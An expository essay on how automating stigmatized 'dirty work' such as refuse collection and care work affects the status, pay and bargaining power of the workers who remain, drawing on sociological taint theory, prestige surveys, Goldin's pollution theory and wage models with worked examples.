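# Automating stigmatized work: what happens to the status, pay and bargaining power of the workers who remain

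## What makes work stigmatized, and what its workers can gain or lose

Every society depends on some jobs that lower the standing of the people who do them, such as collecting refuse, clearing sewers, guarding prisoners and washing people who can no longer wash themselves. Sociologists call these jobs dirty work. Machines took over parts of this work long ago, and AI systems are now taking over more. Writing on automation focuses mostly on how many jobs disappear, with less attention to the workers who keep theirs. Those workers may gain respect and higher wages, or they may be left with the worst parts of the old job and less power to refuse them.

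Suppose a city replaces a refuse crew of three, in which one person drives and two tip the bins by hand, with a single driver who empties the bins from the cab using a mechanical arm. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026), a review of how roboticists use those three words, lists what changes for the driver. The job no longer involves lifting bins, which prevents many back injuries and muscle strains. But the driver loses the company of the crew and much of the variety, and may feel watched all day by the truck's sensors and cameras. The two loaders may have moved to another route or lost their jobs, and someone still has to collect items the arm cannot lift, such as sofas. The new truck does not by itself determine what the driver earns, or whether people on the route see a driver or a garbage man.

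### Hughes on dirty work

The American sociologist Everett Hughes brought the term "dirty work" into research in a 1951 essay, reprinted in his book *Men and Their Work* (1958). He thought of a job as a bundle of activities, some of which are the dirty work of that trade. He wrote that such an activity may be simply disgusting, or it may be a symbol of degradation, "something that wounds one's dignity" (quoted in Torelli 2020, *Piecing Together the Meaning of “Dirty Work”*). This matters for automation because a machine usually takes over a few activities and leaves the rest to workers.

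Hughes's later essay, "Good People and Dirty Work" (1962), is darker. *How our lives depend on dirty work* (McBain, 2021) traces it to a 1948 conversation in Frankfurt in which a German architect told Hughes how ashamed he was of the Nazi atrocities, then added that there had, after all, been a Jewish "problem" that needed settling somehow. Hughes came to ask what respectable people leave to others and prefer not to know about. The journalist Eyal Press, in an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) carried, reads this as an argument about delegation, in which the public hands the work to agents and then disowns them, while its "unconscious mandate" keeps them doing it.

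Ordinary jobs have the same arrangement, though with far less guilt. The public gets clean streets, meat and locked prisons, while the people who provide them are stigmatized. Much of the work happens at night or behind walls, so those who benefit rarely have to think about it. Nakajima and colleagues cite an ethnography of New York sanitation workers who knew that the city needed them but still felt invisible to the people they served. Automation can make workers even less visible. When companies first put driverless cars on the road, few outsiders knew that technicians were helping the cars remotely whenever they got stuck.

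Press uses the term "dirty work" more narrowly. In an interview with Liu, in *How America Learned to Outsource Its Dirtiest Work to the Least Powerful*, he reserves it for work that does substantial harm to others, damages the worker as well, and has society's tacit approval. This includes the work of drone operators and slaughterhouse workers but would exclude refuse collection. Most research on occupations uses a wider definition that covers any work society regards as physically, socially or morally degrading.

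### Three kinds of taint

The usual form of the wider definition comes from *How can you do it?* (Ashforth and Kreiner, 1999), which distinguishes three sources of taint, the mark that a job leaves on its workers' standing. Physical taint comes from waste, death or danger, as with refuse collectors, morticians and miners. Social taint comes from regular contact with stigmatized people, as with prison officers, or from a servile position, as with domestic cleaners and chauffeurs. Moral taint comes from acts that people see as sinful, deceptive or intrusive, and the usual examples are debt collectors and exotic dancers. Ashforth and Kreiner wanted to explain why people in such jobs so often keep their self-respect. Their answer was taint management, the things workers and managers do to resist or reduce the stigma.

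Taint also comes in degrees. Simpson and Simpson, in *‘Embodying’ Dirty Work*, a review of the literature, describe a later refinement that separates breadth from depth. Breadth is how much of the work people see as dirty, or how central the dirt is to the job's identity. A mortician's taint is broader than a physician's because morticians always deal with dead bodies and physicians only sometimes do. Depth is how intense the dirt is and how directly the worker is exposed to it. The mechanical arm reduces the depth of the driver's taint because the driver no longer touches the bins, but the breadth may hardly change because the driver still operates a garbage truck. Breadth could even rise for a worker whose whole job is now to fetch what the arm leaves behind.

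The stigma attached to a task can change. Slutskaya and Game (2023), in *Dirty Work*, treat taint as a product of a particular society at a particular time, and Ashforth and Kreiner, in *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, give a small example. A Chinese doctoral student told them that pupils at her schools cleaned the classrooms and toilets themselves, and nobody found it especially degrading. At her university in Beijing, janitors did the cleaning. She felt some guilt at first, then came to see it as someone else's profession. The task was the same, but it had become a separate job done by other people.

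Researchers disagree about who decides that a job is dirty. For Ashforth and Kreiner, a job is dirty if a critical mass of outsiders see it that way, even if not everyone does. Torelli, who studied staff in homeless shelters, holds that only the workers can say, and that an analyst who calls their job dirty may be imposing a stigma they do not feel. Outsiders' views have to count when the question is workers' status, because status depends on how other people regard them. Torelli's point is stronger when an employer is choosing which task to automate. Workers may most want to be rid of a task the public has never seen, and may take pride in one that disgusts the public.

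### Taint and prestige

Taint overlaps only loosely with low pay, little skill and a high risk of injury. Refuse collection in the United States is dangerous, with a rate of injury and illness that Nakajima and colleagues put at 3.6 times the national average. But surgeons work in blood and are about as respected as people in any occupation. In a hospital that the sociologist David Sudnow studied in the 1960s, the morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before going into the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. Ashforth and Kreiner's explanation is that people associated blood on the attendant with death and blood on the surgeons with saving lives.

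Researchers usually measure such differences with surveys of occupational prestige. Smith and Son (2014), in *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey*, describe the main American one, which is part of a long-running national survey. Interviewers asked 1,001 adults to sort 90 cards, each with a job title, into a ladder of nine boxes by the job's social standing. Everyone rated the same 20 titles, and each of the other 840 was rated by one of twelve groups, so a typical score rests on about 80 people. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, convert the ratings to scores from 0 to 100 with the formula 12.5 × (rating − 1). They also model each rating as an overall mean plus an effect of the title, an effect of the rater and an error, and keep only the title's part, so that a generous rater does not inflate a job's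 score.

From this survey, Nakajima and colleagues report scores of 34.22 for refuse and recycling collectors, 25.41 for embalmers and 46.5 for personal care aides. The figures for refuse collectors and care aides closely match the original ratings, but the embalmer figure looks like a mistake. Raters gave embalmers a mean of 4.5, which converts to about 44, and the adjustment for generous raters is unlikely to lower that by eighteen points. A score of 25.41 would need a mean rating of about 3.0, which is what raters gave street sweepers. In the original data, embalmers score higher than refuse collectors.

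| Title on the card | Mean rating (1–9), Smith and Son | Score by the 0–100 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 7.7 | 84 |
| Fireman | 5.7 | 59 |
| Eldercare aide | 4.9 | 49 |
| Embalmer | 4.5 | 44 |
| Backhoe operator | 4.3 | 41 |
| Lobbyist | 4.2 | 40 |
| Prison guard | 4.2 | 40 |
| Garbage collector | 3.8 | 35 |
| Street-sweeper operator | 3.3 | 29 |
| Street sweeper | 3.0 | 25 |
| Ditch digger | 2.7 | 21 |
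| Envelope stuffer | 2.5 | 19 |

Envelope stuffers handle nothing foul but score well below garbage collectors, so a low prestige score does not prove that a job is tainted. Danger alone does not explain the scores either, since firefighters and prison guards both face it and firefighters score nearly twenty points higher. Tracy and Scott (2006), as reported by Ashforth and Kreiner, attribute firefighters' better reputation partly to their association with masculine heroism, whereas prison officers are associated with caregiving, which is seen as feminine. Ashforth and Kreiner name lobbyists as an example of dirty work with high prestige, but American raters put them level with prison guards, so moral taint can apparently lower respect for a white-collar job considerably.

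Two pairs of job titles offer indirect evidence of how a machine affects a worker's standing. A backhoe operator scores twenty points above a ditch digger, but a street-sweeper operator scores only about four above a street sweeper. A four-point gap means little in this survey, because "funeral director" and "funeral home director", which are surely the same job, scored more than seven points apart. Both pairs compare titles in a single year, so they do not show whether a digger who learned to drive a backhoe gained standing. The operators may also have had more training and better pay to begin with.

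### Status, pay and voice

Status is the respect that an occupation and its workers receive. Prestige scores are the most convenient measure, but they show how people rate a job title, which is different from how they treat the workers. Workers' own reports describe some of that treatment. Nakajima and colleagues cite a study of waste pickers in Bogotá and Durban in which 80 percent reported repeated harassment by the public and 97 percent called social exclusion a significant issue in their daily work.

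Pay is mostly simpler to measure, as long as hourly and yearly figures are kept separate. When Hout and colleagues measured the pay of occupations by the hour, fewer physicians than nurse practitioners cleared their threshold, because physicians work such long hours. Similarly, a refuse truck driver on a longer route may earn more per year but no more per hour. The useful comparisons are with what the same workers earned before the machine was introduced and with what similar workers earn where it has not been.

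Status and pay are related. When Hout and colleagues predicted occupations' prestige from earnings and workers' education, the two factors had about equal weight. A raise might therefore bring some respect, but the pattern comes from comparing occupations at one date and may not hold for a single occupation whose wages rise while its stigma remains.

Voice is workers' ability to influence decisions about their work, through unions, contracts, law or politics. Researchers have no nine-box ladder for measuring it. They count union members, workers under a collective agreement as a share of the workforce, or strikes, and sometimes ask whether anybody consulted the workers before the machine arrived. Voice is different from autonomy on the job, though the two are easy to confuse. In US Department of Labor data that Nakajima and colleagues cite, 39 percent of refuse collectors say they are free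 to set their own tasks, priorities or goals, which is a measure of autonomy. A driver with that freedom may choose the order of the streets but have no say over whether a camera goes into the cab.

### Who remains

Remaining workers are those who still have a job in an occupation after machines have taken over part of its work. They fall into three groups with quite different prospects. Operators run or supervise the machine, like a refuse truck driver using a joystick. Residual manual workers do by hand what the machine cannot reach or do cheaply, such as collecting a sofa left on the pavement or rubbish from an alley too narrow for the truck. Exception workers deal with the machine's failures and the cases it passes on, like the technicians who help a driverless car when it gets stuck.

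The average wage across all workers can be badly misleading. Suppose a city runs three refuse crews, each with a driver earning $24 an hour and two loaders earning $18, for a mean wage of $20. The city buys three automated trucks, keeps the three drivers at $24, keeps one loader at $16 to collect what the trucks leave behind, and lays off the other five loaders. The mean wage rises by 10% to $22, but the drivers' pay hasn't changed, and the only worker who still handles refuse earns $2 an hour less.

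Status scores can mislead in the same way, because surveys use one title, "garbage collector," for both the driver and the remaining loader. Ashforth and Kreiner think that equipment such as garbage trucks partly shields its users from being labeled dirty, but also sharpens the contrast with those who still do dirty work. If they are right, the driver's standing could rise while the loader's falls, with little change in the score for the job title.

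Who ends up in the cab is probably not a matter of chance either. Nakajima and colleagues note that in waste collection worldwide, men tend to hold the better-regarded roles collecting metals and women the roles collecting paper and glass. Simpson and Simpson describe how male nurses often move quickly into cleaner, more technical posts. If an employer assigns operators' jobs along the same lines, the average will rise, but the remaining group will be the people who had the least standing to start with. Exception workers may drop out of the figures altogether, since someone who monitors trucks or cars from a distant office may work for a different company under a different job title, and so would not be counted as a refuse collector or a driver.

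## Whether the stigma leaves when a machine takes the dirty task

With a mechanical arm, a refuse driver no longer handles the bins. Whether the stigma also ends depends on its source, which could be the refuse itself, the job, or the kind of people the public expects to do it. It also depends on how the remaining workers protect their self-respect. In many stigmatized jobs, workers rely on colleagues for this, and the machine may replace those colleagues.

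### Insulation and contrast

Ashforth and Kreiner attribute two effects to equipment. It partly protects its users from being labeled dirty, and it makes the people who still do dirty physical work stand out more. The second effect grows as rich economies mechanize and send noxious industries abroad, because fewer people then do such work.

The remaining manual workers are predicted to lose status. The truck doesn't insulate the person who collects sofas from the pavement, and contrast makes that person's position worse, because someone who was one of six loaders is now the only worker in the depot who touches refuse. Operators should benefit from insulation, but the effect of contrast depends on whom people compare them with. If people compare drivers with loaders, drivers gain. If they compare refuse workers with everyone else, few of whom now get dirty at work, drivers may lose standing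 along with loaders. A survey could separate the effects by asking people to rate the two jobs, under different titles, before and after the trucks arrive. Higher ratings for drivers and unchanged ratings for loaders would point to insulation alone, while lower ratings for drivers would mean that contrast outweighs insulation.

Ashforth and Kreiner have no such data, and they call their discussion "somewhat speculative" because little research exists on how context affects these perceptions. They conjecture, for example, that slaughterhouse work carries more stigma in France or Canada than in Cuba or Cambodia. They also suggest that where people have more occupations to choose from, outsiders tend to assume that anyone in a low-prestige dirty job has failed to find something better, and blame the worker for it. That judgment doesn't depend on how much refuse the worker touches, so working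 from a clean cab might not remove it.

Some evidence from London also counts against the idea that machines insulate workers from stigma. For *Beyond the Symbolic*, an ethnography of refuse collectors and street cleaners, researchers spent several days working on a refuse crew. The truck seems to have attracted as much hostility as it deflected. Crew members said that children held their noses at them, and the researchers saw motorists mount the pavement to get around the truck. One collector said a driver had nudged his leg with a car. An automated truck still smells and blocks the road. But these crews were on foot behind the vehicle, and a worker in a closed cab would at least be protected from being nudged by cars.

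### How workers protect their self-respect

Ashforth and Kreiner use taint management to explain why people in dirty jobs so often keep their self-respect. They argue that stigma draws the workers together into a strong occupational or workgroup culture, which gives them ways to defend themselves.

Some of these defenses change what the work means. Reframing gives the stigmatized part of the job a good purpose or denies that it is bad. A manager of debt collectors said that they help customers out of financial difficulty. Recalibrating changes the standard of judgment, so that a small but admirable part of the job counts for more than a large unpleasant one. An exterminator might take most pride in being able to identify insects. Refocusing moves attention to parts of the job that carry no stigma. Home carers emphasize their conversations with clients more than the washing, and a London refuse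 collector described the pleasure of a sunny day with "the lads".

Workers also choose whom to compare themselves with, and they can give outsiders' opinions less weight than those of people who know the job. The London street cleaners did something close to both when they said the really dirty people were members of the public who spat on the pavement or left hedge clippings on a freshly swept street.

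Managers help with much of this. Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues (2007), in *Normalizing dirty work*, interviewed managers in 18 dirty occupations and found four types of practice. HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It*, an article about the study, gives examples:

- Occupational ideologies give the work a purpose, as when dogcatchers think of themselves as preventing bites and rabies.
- Social buffers are networks in which workers share experiences and ways of coping.
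- Confronting clients and the public can mean a chauffeur refusing to act as a client's servant, or a lawyer making the joke about ambulance chasers first.
- Defensive tactics include avoidance, as with a janitor who likes night shifts because the building is empty.

Of the 54 managers, 39 said that society misunderstands their occupation. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist but weaker evidence that they work, since managers have reasons to think well of their own methods. *Identity Dynamics in Occupational Dirty Work*, a theoretical paper from 2006, allows that workers may instead distance themselves from the occupation or have mixed feelings about it.

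Automation should affect these defenses unevenly. Reframing survives, because a lone driver can still say that the city would be filthy without refuse collection. Pride in strength or stamina probably doesn't, because the mechanical arm now does the lifting. Comparison gets easier for drivers, who can look down on workers still collecting by hand. It gets harder for the hand collectors, who have nobody left in the trade to look down on, and being looked down on by drivers would add to their stigma.

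### When the crew shrinks to one

A work culture needs more than one person, and the London study allows a rough comparison between workers who have colleagues around them and workers who don't. Refuse collectors worked in teams. Pullers gathered the sacks into piles, loaders threw them into the truck, and a skilled driver usually led the crew. Street cleaners mostly worked alone, each with a barrow, a broom and a pager that let managers track their progress, which many resented.

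Banter and camaraderie gave the crews some defense against insults, and the researchers found that the cleaners had less access to it. One collector, after describing abuse from the public, said he reminded his crew how quickly the same people would complain if nobody took their rubbish. Nobody offered that reassurance to the cleaner whose local member of parliament "just looks through me", or to another who watched people drop litter on a street he had just swept and felt he couldn't say anything. The cleaners still kept some of their pride, calling the job an essential service, and one described the satisfaction of looking back at a street he had finished. This fits the idea that people can reframe their work alone but find it harder to shrug off contempt without company.

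The comparison is weak because the researchers interviewed only 13 street cleaners and 8 refuse and recycling workers, and the jobs differ in other ways. A refuse round stays finished for a week, while litter can return to a swept street within minutes, which would discourage anyone. None of these workers had lost a crew to a machine. The crews' banter also faded during the day as people tired. In principle, a city could buy the mechanical arm and keep two people in the cab, who would tire less and still have someone to talk to, but it would give up much of the saving in wages.

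Humor is probably the defense that automation weakens most, because most jokes about the work need a listener who knows it. Tracy, Myers and Scott (2013), using data from three occupations, including prison officers, argue that joking is central to how employees make sense of threatening tasks and clients and keep their identity. The setting matters too. Ashforth and Kreiner cite a study in which surgeons, who handled pus and blood calmly in the operating room, looked away in disgust from a film of a doctor draining sores. If composure depends that much on place and routine, a worker whom automation moves to a cab or a remote desk may have to learn it again.

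Ashforth and Kreiner also expect people who face stigma individually to vary more in how well they cope than people who face it as a group. They were comparing individualist with collectivist countries, but the reasoning seems to apply to lone operators too. Some drivers may enjoy the quiet while others do badly, so average job satisfaction may change little.

### Specialization

Chinese pupils who cleaned their own school toilets did not find the task especially degrading, which suggests that some of the stigma arises when a shared chore becomes one group's job. Ashforth and Kreiner think this specialization has shaped what people see as dirty work more than any other effect of economic and technological development. Once people can hand a chore to specialists, they can also look down on them. People now hand over even tasks as personal as visiting a grave.

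Automation can make the remaining jobs more specialized even when it reduces the total amount of work. Suppose a city has six loaders, each of whom spends one hour of an eight-hour day on the worst items, such as burst bags and rotting furniture, and seven hours on ordinary bins. Automated trucks take over the 42 hours of ordinary loading, and the city keeps one loader to do the remaining six hours. The amount of foul work is unchanged and five people no longer do any of it, but the remaining loader now spends six hours a day on it instead of one and does little else.

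If specialization is a source of stigma, how a city divides those six hours matters as much as the machine does. Three drivers and the loader could each take an hour and a half, so that the worst part was nobody's whole job. The stigma might then fade or spread to the drivers, and the theory doesn't predict which. The evidence that specialization is a source of stigma is also thin, resting largely on historical argument and one student's recollection. The authorities at that student's schools praised cleaning as "most glorious", which could have protected the pupils' self-respect as much as sharing the work did.

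### Goldin's pollution theory

The economic historian Claudia Goldin developed her pollution theory of discrimination to explain why men who are happy to live with women have so often objected to working alongside them. The "pollution" is a loss of occupational prestige, not contact with waste. *Comment on "A Pollution Theory of Discrimination"* (Rouse, 2014) describes a model in which society gives more prestige to occupations that need more of some skill, such as strength or education. Outsiders cannot see how skilled each worker is, but they believe that women have less of the skill on average. When a woman enters an all-male occupation, outsiders cannot tell whether she is qualified or whether a new technology they had not noticed has made the job easier. Her arrival therefore lowers the occupation's prestige, and men who foresee this try to keep women out.

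Seeing a woman in a job can make outsiders much more likely to suspect that a machine has made it easier. Suppose a job requires enough strength that half of men and 5% of women could do it, and that a new machine would let 90% of both do it. Outsiders initially think there is a 20% chance that the employer has bought the machine. If men and women apply in equal numbers and the employer hires at random from those who qualify, a new hire is a woman 9% of the time without the machine and 50% of the time with it. By Bayes' rule, seeing a woman in the job raises outsiders' estimate from 20% to about 58%, while seeing a man lowers it to about 12%. The same reasoning would apply to migrants or any other group of whom outsiders expect less.

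Under Goldin's theory, a machine could lower a dirty job's standing even as it removes the dirt. When the public can see the machine, as with a mechanical arm on a refuse truck, prestige falls because the job needs less skill, whoever holds it, and the entry of women adds no further information. The pollution effect should therefore be stronger where the technology is hidden, as with control-room software. Goldin also expects credentials to weaken the effect, because they prove that a newcomer meets the standard. Ashforth and Kreiner cite a historical study that loosely fits this prediction. American cosmetic surgeons gained respectability in the twentieth century partly by setting up credentialing organizations and joining mainstream medicine, and tattooists made smaller gains through training, sanitation and state regulation. A heavy-vehicle license might do something similar for a truck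 driver, if the public knows the job requires one.

Goldin's own evidence came mainly from office work. In records of about 3,000 clerical and office workers in Philadelphia in 1940, she found some patterns one would expect from the model, such as highly educated women working in more segregated occupations. Rouse points out that a proper test needs unusually detailed data on jobs, qualifications and firms, and suggests an experiment on how the skill a job needs and the number of women in it affect people's beliefs about its prestige.

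Other studies have tested parts of the idea, with mixed results. Researchers in the 1970s reported that students rated masculine professions lower when told that more women were entering them. Shaffer, Gresham and colleagues (1986) could not reproduce this result in *Sex-ratios as a basis for occupational evaluations*. In *Occupational prestige and gender-occupational segregation*, Garcia-Mainar, Montuenga and Garcia-Martin used Spanish survey data from 2007 to 2010 and found lower prestige in occupations with more women, after controlling for working conditions. But they treat occupations with under 20 percent women as an exception, and that group would usually include refuse collection and mining.

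Evidence on pay and men's behavior gives the theory more support. *Occupational gender composition is related to occupational wages* (Taylor, Salim and colleagues, 2026) presents causal evidence from a survey experiment that the share of women in an occupation affects its wages. The economist Jessica Pan found that men left formerly all-male occupations in large numbers once women's share passed a tipping point, according to Equitable Growth's *Gender segregation at work*. According to the American Sociological Association's *Words Matter When It Comes to Wages, Prestige Linked to Female-Associated Jobs*, research by the sociologist Wenhao Jiang found that when the words for an occupation take on more female associations, its prestige tends to fall but its moral standing does not. This change in associations has happened mostly in lower- and middle-income occupations. Dirty jobs are often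 in that range, so the risk to them is plausible, but none of these studies isolates a machine as the cause.

### Dirty work and dirty people

In Goldin's model, the newcomers lower the standing of the job. Ashforth and Kreiner describe a loop in which the job and the workers lower each other's standing, and which can continue after the dirt is gone. People with few alternatives take the dirty jobs, and the public comes to associate their class, race or nationality with dirt and to see any job they fill as dirtier. Eventually people take a group's concentration in the work as proof that it naturally suits them. Ashforth and Kreiner cite African American, Mexican American and Japanese American women in the United States. Discrimination channeled these women into domestic service, and their presence there then seemed to confirm their inferiority. Migration shows how little a person's own qualities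 matter. A corporate manager from Zimbabwe who became a care worker in Britain felt that the job was destroying "the person I know".

A machine that takes over the dirty task removes the stigma only if the stigma depends on the dirt. An experiment in the Indian state of Odisha separates the two unusually well. In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2021) offered 630 male laborers a day's work making paper bags, with a short extra task in private. Some of the extra tasks were linked to a particular caste, one of the hereditary groups that Indian society ranks by status, and each of these was paired with a similar task that was not. Sweeping latrines, which 84% of men in a separate survey associated with the Hadi caste, was paired with sweeping animal sheds, and washing clothes was paired with washing farm tools.

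Men whose own caste was linked to a task accepted the caste-linked version and its counterpart at similar rates. Other men were 23 percentage points less likely to accept the caste-linked version than the other one when the linked caste ranked above their own, and a further 28 points less likely when it ranked below. Telling men that others would learn of their choices made little difference, so fear of gossip doesn't seem to explain the refusals.

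In a second experiment, with 106 workers, 43% refused to spend even ten minutes on a task linked to another caste for ten times their daily wage. The refusal rate was 28 percentage points higher than for the counterpart tasks. Most of those willing to do the task accepted a bonus of a tenth of a day's wage or less.

Oh explains the refusals with a model in which, simplified, a worker's benefit from an offer is M + L − V(t) − F. M is the value of the pay, L is the value of the remaining leisure, and V(t) is the effort and unpleasantness of the extra task, which grow with the time t spent on it. F is a fixed loss that the worker bears in full whenever t is above zero. A machine that cuts an hour of sweeping to ten minutes reduces V but not F. For men who refuse even ten minutes, a partly automated job is therefore almost as unacceptable as the old one, and employers would still have to recruit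 the remaining workers from the castes that already do the task. A machine that did the whole task would remove F, unless running the machine came to count as the same caste's work.

Oh measured which tasks workers refuse, and outsiders' respect for those who accept could follow a different pattern. Caste is also an extreme case, because people inherit the links between groups and tasks and can name them. But where a job has become identified with a race or migrant group, the same distinction suggests that changing who does the work could affect its standing more than changing the tools. An occupation's prestige could then rise after mechanization because the employer gave the operators' jobs to people from a better-regarded group, while the workers who had carried the stigma gained nothing. Experiments and career records also suggest that stigma can follow workers into later jobs.

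Ashforth and Kreiner suggest that workers who accept that their group is naturally suited to dirty work are less likely to resist, while those who believe they hold these jobs because of discrimination are more likely to organize or look for other careers.

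## Pay and bargaining power: the economic models and how they have been tested

A machine can change what the remaining workers earn in several ways at once, and the effects don't all point the same way. When a job gets cleaner, it may lose the extra pay that made up for the dirt. When it loses its simple tasks it may call for scarcer skills, and when it loses its difficult ones almost anybody may be able to do it. An employer who could buy a machine has less reason to agree to a raise, even without buying it. And a driver who does alone what a crew of three used to do can cause more trouble by stopping work. Economists have mostly studied these mechanisms separately, but one simple formula for the hourly wage has room for all of them:

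w = o + d + b(R − o − d)

The outside wage, o, is what the worker could earn in a clean job elsewhere. The cost of the dirt, d, is the extra pay that would make the worker just willing to take the dirty job instead, and it can cover danger and stigma as well as filth. R is the most the employer would pay before turning to an alternative, such as a contractor or a machine. The worker won't accept less than o + d and the employer won't pay more than R, so the wage falls between the two. The worker's share of that gap, b, determines where it falls. If b is 0, the wage is o + d, and if b is 1, it is R.

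A hypothetical refuse loader on a hand crew could earn $15 an hour in a clean job and values avoiding the dirt at $2 an hour, so the least she would accept is $17. The city would pay up to $30 before hiring a contractor, and her union wins her half of the $13 gap, which brings her wage to $23.50. Subtracting $2 for the dirt leaves $21.50 to compare with the $15 she could earn in the clean job.

### Pay for dirt and danger

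Adam Smith argued in 1776 that wages make up for unpleasant work. He observed, in a passage quoted in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), that a blacksmith seldom earns as much as a coal miner, whose work is dirtier, more dangerous and underground. He also listed "the honourableness or dishonourableness of the employment" among the things wages vary with, so he expected stigma itself to raise pay. Economists now call such extra pay a compensating differential.

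In the textbook model, employers compete for workers who can easily move, so there is nothing to bargain over. In the formula, b is 0 and the wage is o + d. If a machine removes dirt that a worker was paid $2 an hour to put up with, the wage drops by $2 and the worker is as well off as before. With bargaining, the worker keeps part of the gain. If the loader's job became perfectly clean, her wage would fall from $23.50 to $22.50. But $2 of the old wage only made up for the dirt, so she would in effect go from $21.50 to $22.50. A lower wage after a clean-up therefore does not by itself show that workers are worse off.

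The loader would be worse off if the city removed her whole premium while part of what it compensated for remained. Suppose $1.20 of her $2 was for the filth and 80 cents was for the public's contempt. The mechanical arm deals with only the filth, so if the city then pays her as though the job were an ordinary driving job, she is 80 cents an hour short. The theory predicts that she would leave and the city would have to restore the 80 cents, but this depends on her having another job to go to.

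Some dirty jobs pay a premium and others don't. Autor and Thompson score American occupations by how much specialized skill their tasks require, and report average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, over 1980 and 2018. Health and nursing aides, who wash and lift sick people, score almost the same as bank tellers. If dirt and strain earned a premium, aides should have been paid noticeably more, but they averaged about $11.40 an hour against $11.70 for tellers. Miners score lower than either and averaged about $21. This looks like the premium Adam Smith predicted for unpleasant work, though unions and the fact that nearly all miners are men may account for much of it. Janitors earned about a quarter more than cashiers, who score slightly lower. The skill score is too crude to give a reliable figure for the difference between dirty jobs that pay extra and those that don't.

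The formula suggests why a premium can disappear. An aide whose best clean alternative pays $12 and who puts the cost of the work at $3 needs $15 to take the job. That is a premium over her own alternative, but comparing her pay with that of an office worker on $20 shows only that the dirtier job pays less. Employers also need to compensate only the last person they have to recruit, who may mind the work less than most people or have fewer choices.

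Stigma can push pay in both directions. It reduces the number of people willing to apply, which should raise wages, but it can also shut those who do apply out of better jobs, which weakens their outside options. Where people turn a task down at almost any wage, as many of the men in Oh's Odisha experiment did, employers won't pay enough to change their minds. It is far cheaper to recruit from the caste already associated with the task, whose members have less to lose by doing it and often have few alternatives. The workers who do the task therefore don't receive the higher wage Smith expected, even though those who refuse it would demand one.

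Automating the dirty parts of a job is therefore most likely to lower pay where workers earn a premium for doing them, as miners perhaps do. Aides and cleaners earn little such premium, so less lifting and less contact with waste would be almost entirely a gain for them.

Research on industrial robots supports the physical side of that gain. *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American local labor markets by their exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. In German data that followed the same individuals over time, robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. The study also found more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems in the more exposed American areas, but no such effect in Germany. These American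 findings cover whole communities, including people who lost their jobs or feared they would, so they don't show that the remaining workers became unhappier.

*Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (2024), by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, is closer to that question because it uses surveys of workers. Across 20 European countries, workers in industries that adopted more robots found their work less meaningful and reported less autonomy and weaker relationships at work, though they felt no less competent. These losses increase d in the formula. A refuse driver whose back no longer hurts, but who now spends eight hours alone following a screen, has swapped one hardship for another, so d could rise or fall overall. If employers notice only the improvement in safety, they will think the job deserves less extra pay than its workers do.

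### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson, economists at MIT, start with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two clerical jobs that computers changed heavily after 1980. Both involved a lot of routine work that software could take over, so most theories would predict similar outcomes for them. But software took over the routine bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them with problem-solving that requires training. Inventory clerks no longer had to calculate prices or check stock against specifications, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving, which most adults can do.

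Their model assumes that a worker can do every task at or below her own level of expertise and none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks in it that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter. If machines take over simple tasks, the entry requirement stays the same, each worker spends more time on skilled work, wages rise and employment falls. If machines take over the hardest tasks, the requirement drops, more people can do the job, employment rises and wages fall. In the model, automation always raises total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

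To test this, they measured expertise from the wording of official task descriptions rather than from their own opinion of each job. Words that are rare in ordinary reading and tend to appear only in one field, such as "conduit" in the description of electricians, usually mark specialized knowledge. They scored words using frequencies from a guide based on 6,333 texts used in American schools and colleges, and gave each task the average score of its words. Then they compared the government's 1977 dictionary of occupations with its 2018 successor. A language model converted each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them match tasks that were worded differently but had similar meanings. Tasks from 1977 without a close match in 2018 counted as removed, and tasks from 2018 without a close match in 1977 counted as added. They compared the resulting changes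 in expertise for 303 occupations, covering nearly the whole US workforce, with census data on pay and employment.

The two clerical jobs went the way the model predicts:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

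Bookkeepers' pay rose 39% while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13% while their number almost tripled.

Across all 303 occupations, a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise went with about 18% higher wages, and a 0.1-standard-deviation increase went with about 5% lower employment per decade. Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay, so the model's trade-off between them applies only to changes in expertise.

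Those are correlations, and a growing occupation might change its tasks for reasons unrelated to machines. Autor and Thompson therefore estimated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had only lost the routine tasks it had in 1977. This is a reasonable stand-in for automation, because routine tasks made up 66% of the tasks that vanished over the period and only 17% of the new ones. Wages fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the skilled ones and rose where they had been the simple ones. The employment result is weaker, and was not statistically significant until they left out four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The model assumes that some work always remains for people to do, but very little remained in those four occupations.

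The framework fits dirty work well in one respect, because the dirtiest task is often the simplest. Automating bin-lifting leaves a refuse crew with driving, route knowledge and running a hydraulic arm, for which a city needs someone with a license. In the formula, o rises because other employers also want licensed drivers, and R may rise too. If a self-driving truck did the steering instead and a person rode along to pick up sofas, the machine would have taken the skilled part of the job and left the dirty part. The model predicts more applicants and lower pay for that job.

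Autor and Thompson's model explains less about who gets which job. It takes the mix of tasks in each job as given, but a city can change that mix by putting licensed drivers in the cabs and hiring separate helpers to load bulky items such as sofas, as some American refuse companies do. This splits the old occupation into a better-paid one and a worse-paid one. The data also don't show clearly what happened to individual workers. When an occupation's average wage falls, existing workers may be earning less, or newcomers with less training may be pulling the average down. Autor and Thompson found signs of both but couldn't separate them with confidence.

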